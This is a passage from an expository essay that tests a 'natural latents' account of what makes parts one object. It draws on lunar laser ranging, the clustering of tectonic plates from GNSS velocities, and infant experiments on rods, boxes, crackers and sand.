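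These figures describe the timing and are weak evidence of whether the Moon is rigid. Before calculating the scatter, Bargiacchi and colleagues subtracted a smooth curve from each session's ranges, which removes any slow movement of the ground along with errors in the predicted orbit. Testing rigidity takes years of ranges to several reflectors, and most of those ranges are less precise. Ke, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the equivalence principle with lunar laser ranging residuals*, put the average uncertainty at 2 cm or better in every year since 2006, with most points from Apache Point in New Mexico below 1 cm. *Inspiralling Binary merger parameter reconstruction with lunar and satellite Laser Ranging* (2026) gives one to two millimetres for that station.

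### One orbit and one rotation for every reflector

Ke and colleagues analysed 35,069 normal points, the latest from 2024, to the five older reflectors. Apart from small relativistic corrections, their model of where reflector $i$ is at a given moment is the rigid-body equation with one extra term:

$$r_i = R + Q\,(s_i + d_i)$$

The pose, $R$ and $Q$, is the same for all five reflectors. The coordinates $s_i$ differ between reflectors but stay constant over the half-century, and $d_i$ is a small displacement due to tides.

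*Role of lunar laser ranging* (2019) describes how such solutions work. It fits the Moon's position and velocity at one starting date, along with its three orientation angles and their rates of change. Mechanics then determines the pose at every other date. Twelve starting numbers and a set of physical constants must therefore fit all the ranges, without a new pose for each night.

A range is a single number, so one reflector at one moment gives almost no information about the Moon's orientation. *Laser Ranging to the Lost Lunokhod 1 Reflector* (2010) shows how much several reflectors add. The ranges to different reflectors disagreed systematically with the predictions, which indicated an error in the Moon's predicted orientation. The researchers corrected the orientation using the reflectors other than Lunokhod 1, then used the corrected orientation to locate the lost rover on the Moon.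 At one moment, ranges to the three Apollo reflectors determine the average distance and two of the three orientation angles. They can't determine the third, rotation about the line of sight, because that rotation moves each reflector sideways without changing its distance. That angle has to come from ranges measured at other times and from other stations.

This is close to the proposal's picture of finding the rest of the Moon from one crater, except that it takes several widely spaced points and a theory of how the Moon moves. The evidence that the Moon's geometry lasts is more direct. Five fixed sets of coordinates fit decades of ranges well enough for Ke and colleagues to look for a monthly change of about a millimetre in the residuals. They were testing whether Earth and the Moon fall toward the Sun at the same rate, and found no difference. However, they rejected about 2 percent of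 the data points as outliers, and five places on the near side are a small sample of the whole Moon.

### Tides in solid rock

Earth's gravity stretches the solid Moon slightly. According to Ke and colleagues, this tide changes the measured distance by up to 65 cm, about one five-millionth of the Moon's diameter.

Much of the 65 cm is a permanent part of the Moon's shape, because the Moon keeps nearly the same face toward Earth. Ke and colleagues use a formula in which the height of the bulge falls with the cube of the distance to Earth, which varies between roughly 356,000 and 407,000 kilometres. A bulge of 65 cm at the closest approach is therefore still about 44 cm high at the farthest. By this rough estimate, only some 20 cm comes and goes, or about one part in 17 million of the Moon's diameter. On a model Moon one metre across, that would be about 60 nanometres, roughly a thousandth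 of the width of a human hair and far less than a wooden chair bends when someone sits on it.

The theory of natural latents measures errors in bits, however, and by that measure the tide is not always negligible. Suppose someone knows the Moon's pose but has never heard of lunar tides, and two reflectors rise and fall together with a standard deviation of 7 cm, which matches a 20 cm swing. By the bell-curve formula used earlier for two noisy readings, the information the reflectors still share depends on how precisely the observer can measure them:

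| Ranging error | Information shared because of the tide (bits) |
|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0.01 |
| 1 cm | 2.3 |
| 1 mm | 5.6 |

As ranging improved from decimetres to millimetres over the life of the programme, the Moon's pose went from mediating almost perfectly to leaving several bits unexplained. Any real body will fail the mediation condition if the instruments are good enough, so a claim that a body's pose is a natural latent needs a stated precision and a stated set of parts.

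This problem is easy to fix for the Moon. The tide depends mostly on Earth's distance and direction as seen from the Moon, and an observer who knows the Moon's pose relative to Earth already has both. The observer also needs to know how far lunar rock yields to a given pull. Geophysicists describe this with a constant called a Love number, and the 2019 solution fits one to the ranges, along with a short delay in the response. Given these constants, the pose accounts for nearly all of the tide. This also answers the worry about conditioning on background facts better than the chair's acoustics did, because these facts can be stated briefly and are the same for every part of the surface.

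### A core that turns separately

The Moon's interior is a more serious exception. In *Lunar Laser Ranging Science*, Williams, Boggs and colleagues infer from how the Moon's rotation loses energy that it has a fluid core about 20 percent of the Moon's radius. The core is less than 1 percent of the Moon's volume, but it doesn't have to turn with the rock around it. The 2019 solution gives the core its own angular velocity.

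The evidence for the core's separate rotation is indirect, and its effects on the ranges are small. *INPOP new release* (2014) concluded from the errors left by an American model of the lunar orbit that a core was necessary and that friction between it and the solid mantle mattered. But when the team added a core to its own model, using values close to the American ones, the fit did not improve significantly, so they left it out. Ke and colleagues include three small corrections to the Moon's rotation to account for how tides dissipate energy. These corrections change the distance by up to 6.5 cm and reduce the typical misfit by about 1 cm.

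Someone who can locate every other crater from Tycho still can't tell how fast the core is turning. The Moon's orientation is therefore redundant only over its solid outer parts, although all of it shares the same orbit. Sharing the Moon's pose is neither necessary nor sufficient for being part of it, because the core is part of the Moon despite not sharing its rotation, and the abandoned lunar lander shares the Moon's pose but isn't part of it.

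### Fitting one rotation to each plate

In their fit to the lunar ranges, Ke and colleagues gave the stations on Earth velocities as well as positions, because the ground under the stations drifts. Earth's outer shell consists of about a dozen large plates and many smaller ones, which move past one another by centimetres a year.

A rigid plate that stays on the surface of a sphere can only rotate about an axis through the centre. Its motion therefore takes three numbers, which make up its Euler vector $\Omega$, and a station at position $r$ has velocity

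$$v = \Omega \times r$$

This is the rigid-body velocity formula with Earth's centre fixed, so stations near the axis hardly move.

Vardić, Clarke and Whitehouse, in *A GNSS velocity field for crustal deformation studies*, calculated the velocities of stations around the world from daily positions measured by GPS and similar satellite systems between 1996 and 2017. They assigned each station to a plate from an existing map and fitted one rotation to each plate. The median difference between a station's horizontal velocity and the velocity predicted by its plate's rotation was 0.60 mm a year worldwide, 0.44 in Europe and 0.68 in North America. The uncertainty of the station velocities is mostly within 0.5 mm a year, so much of the misfit in Europe could be measurement error.

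The fit is better than it would be for whole plates, because Vardić and colleagues had already removed stations in areas of high tectonic strain. The result applies to the interiors of plates and doesn't show how rigid they are near their edges.

Even plate interiors deform a little. Land that lay under or near the ice sheets of the last ice age is still adjusting to their loss, which moves neighbouring stations in related ways. If the plate's rotation is already known, one station's motion there still provides information about its neighbour's. This shared motion is hard to describe with a short formula. Vardić and colleagues tried to subtract it using 117 different models of ice and Earth, but in Europe the best model reduced the median misfit only from 0.44 to 0.40 mm a year, and the worst raised it to 0.78 mm.

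### Finding the plates from their motion

Vardić and colleagues took the plates from a map, so their fit can't show which places belong to the same plate. In *Global Distribution of Tectonic Plates Revealed by the Cluster Analysis*, Okazaki, Takahashi and colleagues tried to recover the plates from the velocities of 206 stations without using the map.

The velocity of a single station leaves one of the three components of $\Omega$ unknown, because spinning the plate about the station itself wouldn't change that velocity. Each station's velocity is therefore consistent with a line of possible rotations in the space whose axes are the components of $\Omega$. If the plate is rigid, the lines for all its stations should cross at a single point, the plate's Euler vector.

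Lines from different plates may also cross by chance, so Okazaki and colleagues looked for places where many lines converge. They started with a guess on each line and repeatedly moved it toward the guesses on other lines, giving increasing weight to the near ones. They then repeatedly merged the two closest groups of guesses until one remained. The misfit levelled off at about six groups, so they chose six. The table gives their angular misfits as speeds on the ground, and "top speed" is the speed a quarter of the way around the globe from the axis.

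| Plates in the group | Stations | Top speed (mm/year) | Typical misfit (mm/year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasia, Nubia, Somalia, Antarctica, Amurian, Caribbean, Sunda | 99 | 29 | 3.4 |
| Pacific | 23 | 76 | 0.8 |
| North and South America | 54 | 17 | 2.1 |
| Arabia, India | 8 | 59 | 1.5 |
| Nazca | 3 | 71 | 0.15 |
| Australia | 19 | 70 | 0.6 |

The algorithm put all the Pacific plate's stations in one group and all the Australian plate's in another, with no stations from other plates in either. The misfits were about 1 percent of the plates' top speeds. The Nazca plate's misfit was tiny, but this means less because it is easy to fit one rotation to three stations. These results partly answer the worry that one must already have identified an object to collect its parts, since the algorithm began with unlabelled velocities and ended with groups that geologists recognise. However, the choice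 of stations was favourable, because they came from an earlier study that had used them to measure the motion of known plates.

The result also shows that redundancy depends on the size of the parts. Australia's 19 stations are close together compared with the size of Earth, so they constrain one component of the plate's rotation no better than two ideally placed stations would. If each part is a single station, the strong redundancy condition fails, but the weak one can hold if the stations remaining after one is left out are far enough apart.

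The mergers are less encouraging. Eurasia and Antarctica ended up in one group because their rotations are similar, although they are thousands of kilometres apart. North and South America were also merged, although their lines cross at visibly different points. Okazaki and colleagues report that no plate was split between groups until they asked for nine, but their score counts only wrong splits, so putting the whole world in one group would have scored perfectly. Similar motion is good evidence that two stations could belong to one rigid body, but to conclude that they do, a geologist also needs to know that the ground between them is continuous and undeformed.

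### Where the blocks are unclear

Clustering is harder inside the broad zones where plates meet, since the pieces are small and the ground between them is deforming. *Identifying block structure in the Pacific Northwest, USA* divides the stations into two groups, then three, and so on up to 14. It tentatively accepts a boundary that stays in nearly the same place as the number of groups rises, with more confidence if the boundary follows a known geological feature. Three blocks cover all of Oregon and Washington. The researchers chose among the possible divisions partly by geology, so motion alone didn't determine the boundaries.

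Earlier studies of southeastern Tibet reached contradictory results. *Clustering of GNSS Velocities Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) attributes the contradictions to complex deformation, limited data and subjective choices of boundary. It applies a clustering algorithm to about 1,000 station velocities to identify the regions that behave as rigid blocks. An algorithm makes the choice of boundaries repeatable, but it will return blocks even where there are none. If velocity changes smoothly across a region, each additional block reduces the misfit a little, and no particular number of blocks stands out.

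## Experiments on whether infants join parts that move together

When Okazaki and colleagues' algorithm sorted the ground into plates by motion alone, it put Eurasia and Antarctica together. Infants have a similar problem, because they see surfaces at various distances, many partly hidden, and have to work out without being told which ones belong to the same thing. Psychologists have tested whether infants use common motion to do this, and whether other kinds of shared information work as well.

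### Measuring what an infant sees

Four-month-olds can't say how many objects they see, so researchers measure how long they look. Infants who see the same display repeatedly usually look at it less and less, which psychologists call habituation. If a different display then appears, they usually look longer again, and they look longest at displays that adults judge most different from the old one. Researchers therefore take longer looking as a sign that the infant finds a display new.

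To study how infants perceive hidden parts, researchers habituate them to a partly covered object, then remove the cover and show two test displays in turn. Both displays match what the infants saw before but differ in the part that was hidden. If infants look longer at one display, they presumably expected the other.

This preferential looking is hard to interpret without a control group, since infants might simply prefer one of the displays. Also, because habituation ends when an infant happens to have had several short looks in a row, the next look will tend to be longer even if nothing changes. A control group that sees the same test displays after different preparation guards against both problems.

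### A rod behind a block

Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, showed four-month-olds a 53 cm black wooden rod sliding from side to side behind a block. The infants could see its top and bottom but never its middle. For half of them, the rod was two pieces with a gap hidden behind the block. Each trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds, and the trials continued until the looking time on three consecutive trials was at most half that on the first three. They then took the block away and alternated between a complete rod and a broken one with a 10 cm gap, both sliding as before.

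Sixteen infants took part in this condition. Another 16, the baseline group, first saw a display in which the top of the rod moved while the bottom stayed still. Kellman and Spelke compared each infant's first look at each test display with that infant's last look during habituation. In the group that had seen the whole rod slide, looking rose by 32.2 seconds for the broken rod and by only 0.6 seconds for the complete one. In the baseline group, it rose by about eight seconds for both. The first group apparently took the complete rod for the object they had been watching. The effect was brief, with most of the difference coming from the first pair of test trials.

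Further experiments varied what moved and what the ends looked like. The table gives the average rise in looking time, in seconds, with 16 infants in each row:

| What the infants saw first | Rise for the complete object | Rise for the broken object |
|---|---|---|
| Rod sliding behind a still block | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Still rod behind a still block | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Still triangle behind a still block | 3.7 | 3.3 |
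| Still rod behind a sliding block | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Rod and block sliding together | 9.9 | 11.7 |
| Rod and an unlike shape sliding together behind a still block | 5.4 | 19.6 |

The still rod is the most informative of the failures. Adults see its two ends as one rod because they line up and have the same colour and thickness, but the infants showed no preference between the complete and broken test rods. They could tell the two apart, because infants who had first seen a complete rod in full view looked longer at the broken one, and those who had first seen a broken rod looked longer at the complete one. They had also watched the rod and not only the block. In another experiment, the gap in the broken test rod was wider than the block, so some of the rod that had been visible was now missing, and infants looked longer at that display. Kellman and Spelke conclude that the infants saw the rod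 continue behind the block but had no definite impression of what form it took there, much as adults have no definite impression of what is behind their heads.

The positions of the sliding rod's two ends share information. The rod moved along a 15 cm track, so an infant who could judge the position of the top end to within a centimetre would get about four bits about the position of the bottom end. The ends of the still rod share no such information over time, since neither moves. But they do share colour, thickness and direction, so someone who had seen only the top could guess what the bottom looked like. The four-month-olds in these experiments did not use this redundancy.

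When the rod and block slid together, all three visible surfaces had the same motion. The infants may have seen the rod and block as a single body, in which case a rod on its own would be new to them whether it was complete or broken. Their looking times are consistent with this interpretation but don't prove it.

The rod slid without turning, so its parts all had the same velocity. The experiments therefore don't show whether infants would join parts that move rigidly but at different velocities, such as the ends of a turning rod.

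A later experiment raised doubts about using looking time as the measure. Jusczyk, Johnson and colleagues (1999), in *Synchronous change and perception of object unity*, report that Bogartz and Shinskey repeated the task with six-month-olds in 1998. Infants who had seen the partly hidden rod then looked modestly longer at the broken rod, but infants who had just habituated to a broken rod in full view showed a slightly larger preference for it. Novelty can't explain the second group's preference, because they had already seen a broken rod. Jusczyk and colleagues reply that a procedure that fails to produce a novelty preference even with fully visible objects can't reveal much about hidden ones. That is fair, but it also means that longer looking doesn't always indicate novelty. Kellman and Spelke's result is safer because their control groups, who saw rods in full view, did prefer whichever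 rod was new.

### Ends that don't match

In the last row of the table, the top end was the black rod and the bottom end was an irregular red shape with black speckles, not aligned with the rod. Infants still looked longer at the version with a gap, and a control group showed no such preference. Kellman and Spelke conclude that common motion is enough to join two ends, and that colour and shape make no difference at this age.

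The second half of that conclusion is less secure. Looking time rose by 32 seconds more for the broken rod than for the complete rod, but by only 14 seconds more in the version with the unlike shape. The difference between these two results was not statistically reliable, but with 16 infants per group and widely varying looking times, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Experiments from 1996 by Scott Johnson and Richard Aslin, summarised by Jusczyk and colleagues, suggest that alignment does matter. Infants joined moving ends more strongly when the ends lined up than when they didn't. They didn't join them at all when the edges were "not relatable", which roughly means that no smooth continuation behind the block would connect the edges. Infants also didn't join aligned, moving ends on a computer screen when the background had no texture, perhaps because they had less evidence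 that the block was in front of the rod.

Jusczyk and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile this with the earlier conclusion, though they did not test it. The visual system may detect more easily that two edges are moving together when the edges are in line. Alignment would then help infants notice the common motion without itself being evidence that the ends are connected.

Adults use both kinds of evidence. Kellman and Spelke asked ten students to rate the displays from −4 (certainly two objects) to 4 (certainly one). The students judged that the still rod, the still triangle and all the sliding objects were connected, but they were least confident about the rod with the unlike shape.

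### Changing colour together

If parts make up an object because they share information, that information need not concern motion. Max Wertheimer, a founder of Gestalt psychology, similarly regarded common motion as one of many ways in which things can change together. He named the grouping of things that move together "common fate". Jusczyk and colleagues therefore tested whether the two ends of a rod look connected when they change colour or brightness at the same time.

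When the two visible ends of a rod flash together, whether they are lit is an exact natural latent over them. Suppose they are lit half the time and dark half the time. Each end has one bit of entropy and the pair also has one bit, so the ends share one bit. An observer can tell from either end whether both are lit, which satisfies redundancy. Once the observer knows this, one end gives no further information about the other's brightness, which satisfies mediation.

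The adults in the experiment were 20 undergraduates, who saw rods on a computer screen and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the ends were to be connected behind a box. The rod was either straight or bent, and either still or moving. Its colour either stayed the same or cycled from red through purple to blue and back every two seconds. Straight rods got ratings near the top of the scale in every condition, so motion or colour change could hardly raise them. Bent rods got low ratings when they were still and higher ratings when their ends moved together, but changing colour together made no difference.

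The infants were 112 four-month-olds. Some saw rods on a screen, and others saw a real translucent rod with small Christmas lights inside. The procedure was again habituation followed by complete and broken rods, which changed in the same way as before except where the researchers varied the rate of flashing. The table gives average looking times during the test:

| What the rod did | Infants | Broken rod (seconds) | Complete rod (seconds) |
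|---|---|---|---|
| Moved and cycled through colours (screen) | 16 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| Stayed still and cycled through colours (screen) | 16 | 16.7 | 14.7 |
| Stayed still and faded between red and blue (lights) | 16 | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| Stayed still and flashed once a second (lights) | 16 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Stayed still and turned from red to blue once per trial (lights) | 16 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| Stayed still and flashed four times a second (lights) | 16 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
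| Stayed still and flashed once every two seconds (lights) | 16 | 4.5 | 5.7 |

Only the infants who saw the rod move looked reliably longer at the broken rod, though the others had noticed the flashing. In the last two groups, whose test rods flashed at different rates, infants looked at the fast-flashing rods for 5.0 seconds on average and at the slow-flashing ones for 3.2 seconds.

The first two rows give the closest comparison, since those displays were identical except for the motion, but the result is also the least secure. The difference between the two groups fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057), and infants who saw the still rod did look longer at the broken one on the first pair of test trials. Jusczyk and colleagues found clearer differences between the moving rod and three light displays, but those comparisons were between a real rod and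 a picture on a screen. The overall result is persuasive because six different versions of synchronous change all failed, while infants responded to the moving rod as infants had in earlier studies.

The result counts against the idea that people see an object wherever parts share information. Flashing carries only one bit, compared with the three or four that a moving rod provides, but this difference probably doesn't explain the result. A gradual cycle of colours can carry more than one bit, because it passes through several distinguishable stages, and it didn't help either.

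A better reply is that the argument about rigid bodies was specifically about information on pose, and a flash at the top of the rod doesn't indicate where the bottom is. This reply defends the account of the Moon and the chair, but not Wentworth's more general suggestion that objects are good partly because some property, not necessarily a mechanical one, is about the same throughout their parts.

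Jusczyk and colleagues explain the result by arguing that changes in colour are poor evidence of where objects begin and end. When several surfaces brighten together, the lighting has generally changed, and this affects separate objects alike. Leaves on different branches turn yellow in the same weeks, while a single leaf may turn yellow at its edges first.

This explanation suggests a distinction that the two conditions for a natural latent don't make, between a latent that describes a body made of the parts and one that describes something outside the parts that acts on all of them. For example, if a cloud covers the sun, every wall in the street darkens, and the walls then share information about the cloud.

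Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, describes an experiment in which four-month-olds sat in a chair that moved back and forth in an arc while they watched a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. For one group the rod was still, so the images of its two ends moved together across the infants' field of view only because the infants were moving. These infants did not join the ends into one object. For the other group the rod moved with the chair, so its image hardly shifted, and these infants did join the ends. The infants seem to have responded to the rod's motion through the room and discounted the image motion caused by their own movement.

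### Two boxes with a gap between them

In all the experiments with rods, the block hid the place where the ends might have been connected. If infants join whatever moves together, they should also join two things that move together with a visible gap between them. Spelke, von Hofsten and Kestenbaum tested this in *Object Perception in Infancy* (1989), first by watching what infants reached for.

Infants between five and six months old tend to reach for the nearer of two objects and to grasp a single object by its outer edges. The researchers put a small box above a larger one, with the small box nearer to the infant. If infants saw two objects, they should mostly reach for the small box. If they saw one, they should reach all around its edges, most of which belonged to the larger box. The boxes and the background had the same pattern of red and black dots, so infants could not use colour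 to tell them apart.

Each of three experiments had 16 infants. In the first, the boxes were still, and 12 infants directed a larger share of their reaches to the small box when there was a 2 cm gap between the boxes than when they touched. In the second, the boxes always touched, and 14 infants directed a larger share of their reaches to the small box when the two moved in opposite directions than when they moved together. In the third, there was always a gap. Eleven infants directed a larger share of their reaches to the small box when the boxes moved in opposite directions, and five did the reverse, which is within the range of chance. In a direct comparison, the kind of motion affected reaching more when the boxes touched than when there was a gap.

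Spelke, von Hofsten and Kestenbaum conclude that infants see two boxes separated by a visible gap as two objects, whether or not the boxes move together. If so, infants should have reached for the small box more often overall in the experiment with gaps than in the one with touching boxes, where half of the displays looked like one object. But they reached for it less often, 231 times against 261. The researchers attribute this to large differences between individual infants, perhaps because of how they were sitting.

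They therefore checked the conclusion with looking times, using 32 infants of three to four months. Half of them habituated to boxes with a gap, which moved together on some trials and in opposite directions on others. These infants then saw touching boxes, and 13 of the 16 looked longer when the boxes moved together than when they moved in opposite directions. They had seen both motions before, and both test displays had the same new arrangement, so neither of these explains the difference. It makes sense if touching boxes that moved together were the first display in which they saw a single object. The other 16 infants habituated to touching boxes and then saw boxes with a gap, and they had no preference between the two motions. (The researchers also predicted that the first group would habituate faster, having seen the same two objects on every trial, and this did not happen.)

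Infants can treat two objects as one unit when they move together, despite a gap between them that the infants cannot see directly. In a 1985 study, von Hofsten and Spelke placed one object behind another with space between them. Infants reached for the front object separately when both were still, but reached for the two as a unit when they moved together.

The visible gap is a bigger problem for the proposal than the flashing rod, because the shared information is about position. If the boxes always move together, anyone who knows the layout and sees one box can work out where the other is, just as one crater reveals the position of the next. By the test of shared pose, the boxes are one body, but infants treated them as two.

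A defender of the proposal could answer that two boxes with a gap between them may move together now but could easily stop. An observer who has seen other separate things will expect this. Over a wide enough range of situations, separated parts share less information than joined ones. On this view, the gap matters because it helps to predict how much information the parts will share later. The infants' behaviour fits this reply, but it equally fits the view that being connected is part of being an object. As with the probabilities for the Moon, the answer depends on the range of situations over which we measure the shared information.

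### Spelke's four principles

Spelke argues that infants first perceive the surfaces around them, including their distance and motion, and then divide those surfaces into objects. Infants also make this division by touch, which is one reason to think it happens after visual processing. In an experiment by Spelke and Arlette Streri, four-month-olds held a ring in each hand under a cloth, without touching the space between the rings. For some infants, the rings could move only as a rigid pair, and for the others, they moved independently. The infants then saw pictures of connected and separate rings. Compared with infants who had held nothing, each group looked longer at the arrangement that didn't match what it had felt.

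Spelke proposes four principles to account for these findings:

| Principle | Rule | A case it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Two points are on the same object only if a path of connected surface points links them | Two boxes with a visible gap are two objects |
| Boundedness | Two points are on different objects only if no such path links them | Two touching boxes that move together are one object |
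| Rigidity | Surfaces that move in different rigid ways are on different objects, unless a flexible connection is in view | Two rings that move independently are two objects |
| No action at a distance | Surfaces that move together rigidly are connected, unless a gap is in view | The ends of the sliding rod are one object |

Under the principles of cohesion and boundedness, an object extends as far as its spatially connected surface and stays connected as it moves. Common motion alone can't establish this connection, since two pieces can move together with a gap between them. Under the other two principles, motion is evidence of connections the observer can't see. The infant sees two ends sliding together, and if separate things generally move separately, the ends are most likely joined behind the block. None of the principles involves colour or brightness, so they also fit the failures with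 flashing rods.

Cohesion separates the Eurasian and Antarctic plates, which the clustering algorithm merged, because any path over the ground between them crosses places where neighbouring points are moving apart or sliding past each other. This holds however similar the plates' rotations are. Cohesion would also separate the Moon's fluid core from the rock around it if the core slides against that rock, although astronomers count the Moon as one object.

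Boundedness still wrongly counts the abandoned Apollo lander as part of the Moon, because the lander touches the lunar surface and moves with it. Spelke discusses the same difficulty with a horse and rider, who touch and move together. She accepts that her principles can't separate them, or join the ends of a stationary rod, and suggests that people handle such cases by recognising particular kinds of things. The principles would still narrow the possibilities, since nobody who used them would combine the rider's head with a tree in the background.

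The theory of natural latents starts from a given list of parts, and one way to make that list is to use cohesion and include everything that an unbroken surface connects. Pose would then summarise what the connected parts have in common. This account fits the infants' behaviour better than the idea that shared information both selects the parts and summarises what they have in common. But a rule about connected surfaces also handles some cases poorly, such as objects that come apart and piles of loose pieces.

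### Whether infants learn to do this

Kellman and Spelke think that the ability to join moving ends doesn't depend on learning, although four-month-olds have had plenty of time to watch things move. They think it comes from an inborn idea of the world as made up of connected things that move separately and persist. Their evidence is strongest against the theory of Jean Piaget, who held that infants build up their perception of objects over many months by coordinating their actions, because four-month-olds can join the ends of a rod when they can hardly reach for things, let alone search behind them.

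This leaves open the possibility that infants learn by watching. Jusczyk and colleagues, who include Spelke, state that the infants in these studies were too old to settle the question. Sensitivity to common motion could have evolved, or infants could have learned within a few months that common motion is a reliable sign of connection.

Spelke has another argument for an unlearned starting point. To learn that objects tend to have smooth outlines and uniform colours, a child must already be able to pick out some objects and notice what they are like. A child who picks out the first few by their common motion can discover the other clues from those. The argument shows how a rule based on motion would give infants a useful start, but it doesn't prove that they need an inborn rule. The same circularity arose with the Moon and its parts, and clustering algorithms can get around it.

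Infants seem to start using the clues that adults take from still objects one at a time. In Spelke's account of experiments by Hilary Schmidt, five-month-olds were undecided about a stationary, partly hidden shape with aligned edges and a single colour, whereas seven-month-olds saw it as connected. Seven-month-olds were undecided about a display whose ends differed in colour and direction, which children of two and a half saw as two things. Karen Schwartz found that infants joined the parts of a partly covered photograph of a face at five months but not at four, and didn't join the parts of a meaningless shape with the same outline at either age. The ages depend on the method, however. Jusczyk and colleagues mention a study by Amy Needham in which infants of four and a half months used the colour and shape of still objects to tell them apart.

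Infants' response to common motion also changes with age. In 1990 Alan Slater and colleagues habituated newborns to a rod moving behind a block. The newborns then looked longer at a complete rod than at two separate pieces, as if they had seen two pieces before. Four-month-olds show the opposite preference. In 1995 Johnson and Aslin reported that two-month-olds did join the ends of the rod if the block was narrow or had openings that left more of the rod visible.

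Newborns may need to learn what common motion means during their first two months, or they may not see the motion well enough to use it. A 2006 study by Eloisa Valenza and colleagues supports the second explanation. When the rod jumped between positions instead of moving smoothly, which made its motion easier for newborns to detect, they looked longer at the broken rod. If that result is right, infants can use common motion to join parts within days of birth, but only when they can see the motion and enough of the parts.

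## Experiments with splitting objects, piles, liquids and shadows

The rods and boxes in the previous experiments never came apart. Spelke's principle of cohesion requires an object to stay connected as it moves. Researchers can test this principle by breaking an object in front of an infant, or by using something like sand, which was never in one piece.

### A cracker broken in half

Feigenson, Carey and Hauser devised a task in which infants show what they remember by crawling. In *The Representations Underlying Infants' Choice of More* (2002), they put crackers one at a time into two containers while infants of 10 and 12 months watched, then let the infants crawl to either container. The infants chose the larger quantity when the choice was two crackers against one or three against two, but not when it was four against three, four against two or six against three. They did choose six over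 three when they could see the crackers, so they wanted more food but could not keep track of so many hidden pieces. In *Factors influencing infants' ability to update object representations in memory* (2013), Moher and Feigenson point out that an infant doing this task has to update a memory of each container as the crackers go in, hold on to both memories and compare them.

Cheries, Mitroff and colleagues (2008), in *Cohesion as a constraint on object persistence in infancy*, used this task to test the simplest break in cohesion. Infants of 10 and 12 months again watched crackers go into containers, and usually crawled to the one with more. When they saw an experimenter split one of the crackers in half, they no longer chose the larger quantity, even though the researchers had controlled for the total amount of food and the movements involved. If the infants had ignored the split, they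 would have chosen as before.

In the theory of natural latents, the two halves of the cracker share one pose until it breaks, and then each has its own, so one body becomes two. The theory doesn't determine whether either half is the original body, and the infants may have had trouble deciding this too.

Adults can easily see that one object has split in two, but the split still affects how their visual system tracks it. In an experiment by Brian Scholl and two colleagues, 36 students saw two circles on a screen, each containing a letter. The letters vanished and the circles moved for a second. Then a letter appeared in one of the circles, and the students pressed a key to report whether it was one of the original two. People usually respond slightly faster when a letter returns to its original circle than when it appears in the other one. Psychologists take this as evidence that the visual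 system keeps a record, called an object file, of each moving object.

When a circle split in two on the way, both new circles still showed this benefit, but it was less than half as large as for a circle that had only changed course. The other circle, which moved straight ahead, no longer showed a reliable benefit. The visual system may have copied the record to both halves with some loss, or it may have sent the record with one half at random. The response times could not distinguish these possibilities. Cheries argues in *Some surprising limits on infants' persisting object representations* that such constraints are even stronger early in development.

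### Piles of blocks and piles of sand

In 2000 Chiang and Wynn showed eight-month-olds a pyramid of blocks, took it apart into five pieces and put it back together. The infants then failed to track how many pyramids were behind a screen, though they succeeded when the pyramids stayed whole. The pyramids looked the same in both cases when they were hidden, and differed only in whether they had been taken apart earlier.

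Huntley-Fenner, Carey and Solimando (2002), in *Objects are individuals but stuff doesn't count*, noticed that taking a pyramid apart changes its shape as well as breaking it up. To separate the two effects, they compared three things that looked nearly identical at rest: a pile of sand; a solid cone, 15 cm across and 4.5 cm high, coated in sand; and a lump of soft toy material in a sand-coloured cloth, which stayed in one piece but changed shape as it moved. Eight-month-olds handled one of these for 30 seconds, so they knew how it behaved.

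Each infant then saw one item arrive on a small stage. A screen hid it, and a second item arrived behind the screen. When the screen came away, there were either two items or, impossibly, only one. Infants who had kept count should look longer at the single item than they otherwise would. In a second experiment, each item had its own screen, with 16 cm between the two screens. The table gives how much longer, in seconds, infants looked at one item than at two:

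| Item and screens | Infants | Before the test | During the test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid cone, one screen | 16 | −1.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Soft lump, one screen | 14 | −0.1 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| Sand, one screen | 16 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Solid cone, two screens | 16 | −1.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Soft lump, two screens | 16 | −1.9 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Sand, two screens | 15 | 2.2 | 0.0 | −2.2 |

Infants kept track of the solid cone with either arrangement of screens, but they kept track of the soft lump only when each lump had its own screen. Huntley-Fenner and colleagues suggest that the infants may not have been able to tell whether two soft lumps behind one screen had merged into a larger one. Separate screens rule out merging, but the infants still failed to keep track of sand.

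These results also can't be explained by a preference for looking longer at a display the infants have just seen, which is a common objection to such experiments. The single item at the end of a trial was always the one on the stage at the beginning, so this preference would have produced the same result with all three materials.

The failure with sand and two screens is less clear than the others. That group happened to prefer a single pile by 2.2 seconds before the test, which accounts for all of the negative change. During the test they looked equally long at one pile and two. The success with the solid cone in the same experiment narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06), but the sand group differed reliably from each of the other two groups.

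The soft lump counts against the idea that infants track only rigid bodies. It has no fixed geometry, so someone who sees one part can't work out exactly where the others are, yet infants did as well with it as with the cone when the location was unambiguous. The sand result is harder to interpret. Once a pile has settled, the position of any grain gives the positions of the rest to within 15 cm, and all of them are behind the same screen, so the grains share this location as fully as the parts of the cone do. But nothing would keep the grains together if somebody moved the pile.

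*Attentive Tracking of Objects Versus Substances* (vanMarle and Scholl, 2003) tested whether adults can follow several moving targets on a screen when the targets pour from place to place instead of moving like solid objects. According to Cacchione (2014), people tracked the pouring targets less well. In 2004, Scholl and his co-workers described the study as showing that adults have no difficulty tracking through breaks in cohesion as such, but in *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge* (2024), Scholl cites it as showing that these breaks disrupt tracking. If the 2004 description is right, something else about pouring makes tracking harder, perhaps the constant change in shape.

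### What infants expect of liquids

Infants who fail to count piles of sand may still know something about sand. In an earlier version of the sand experiments, eight-month-olds seemed to expect that neither sand nor a solid object would pass through a surface, but they did not seem to expect the sand to come apart when it moved.

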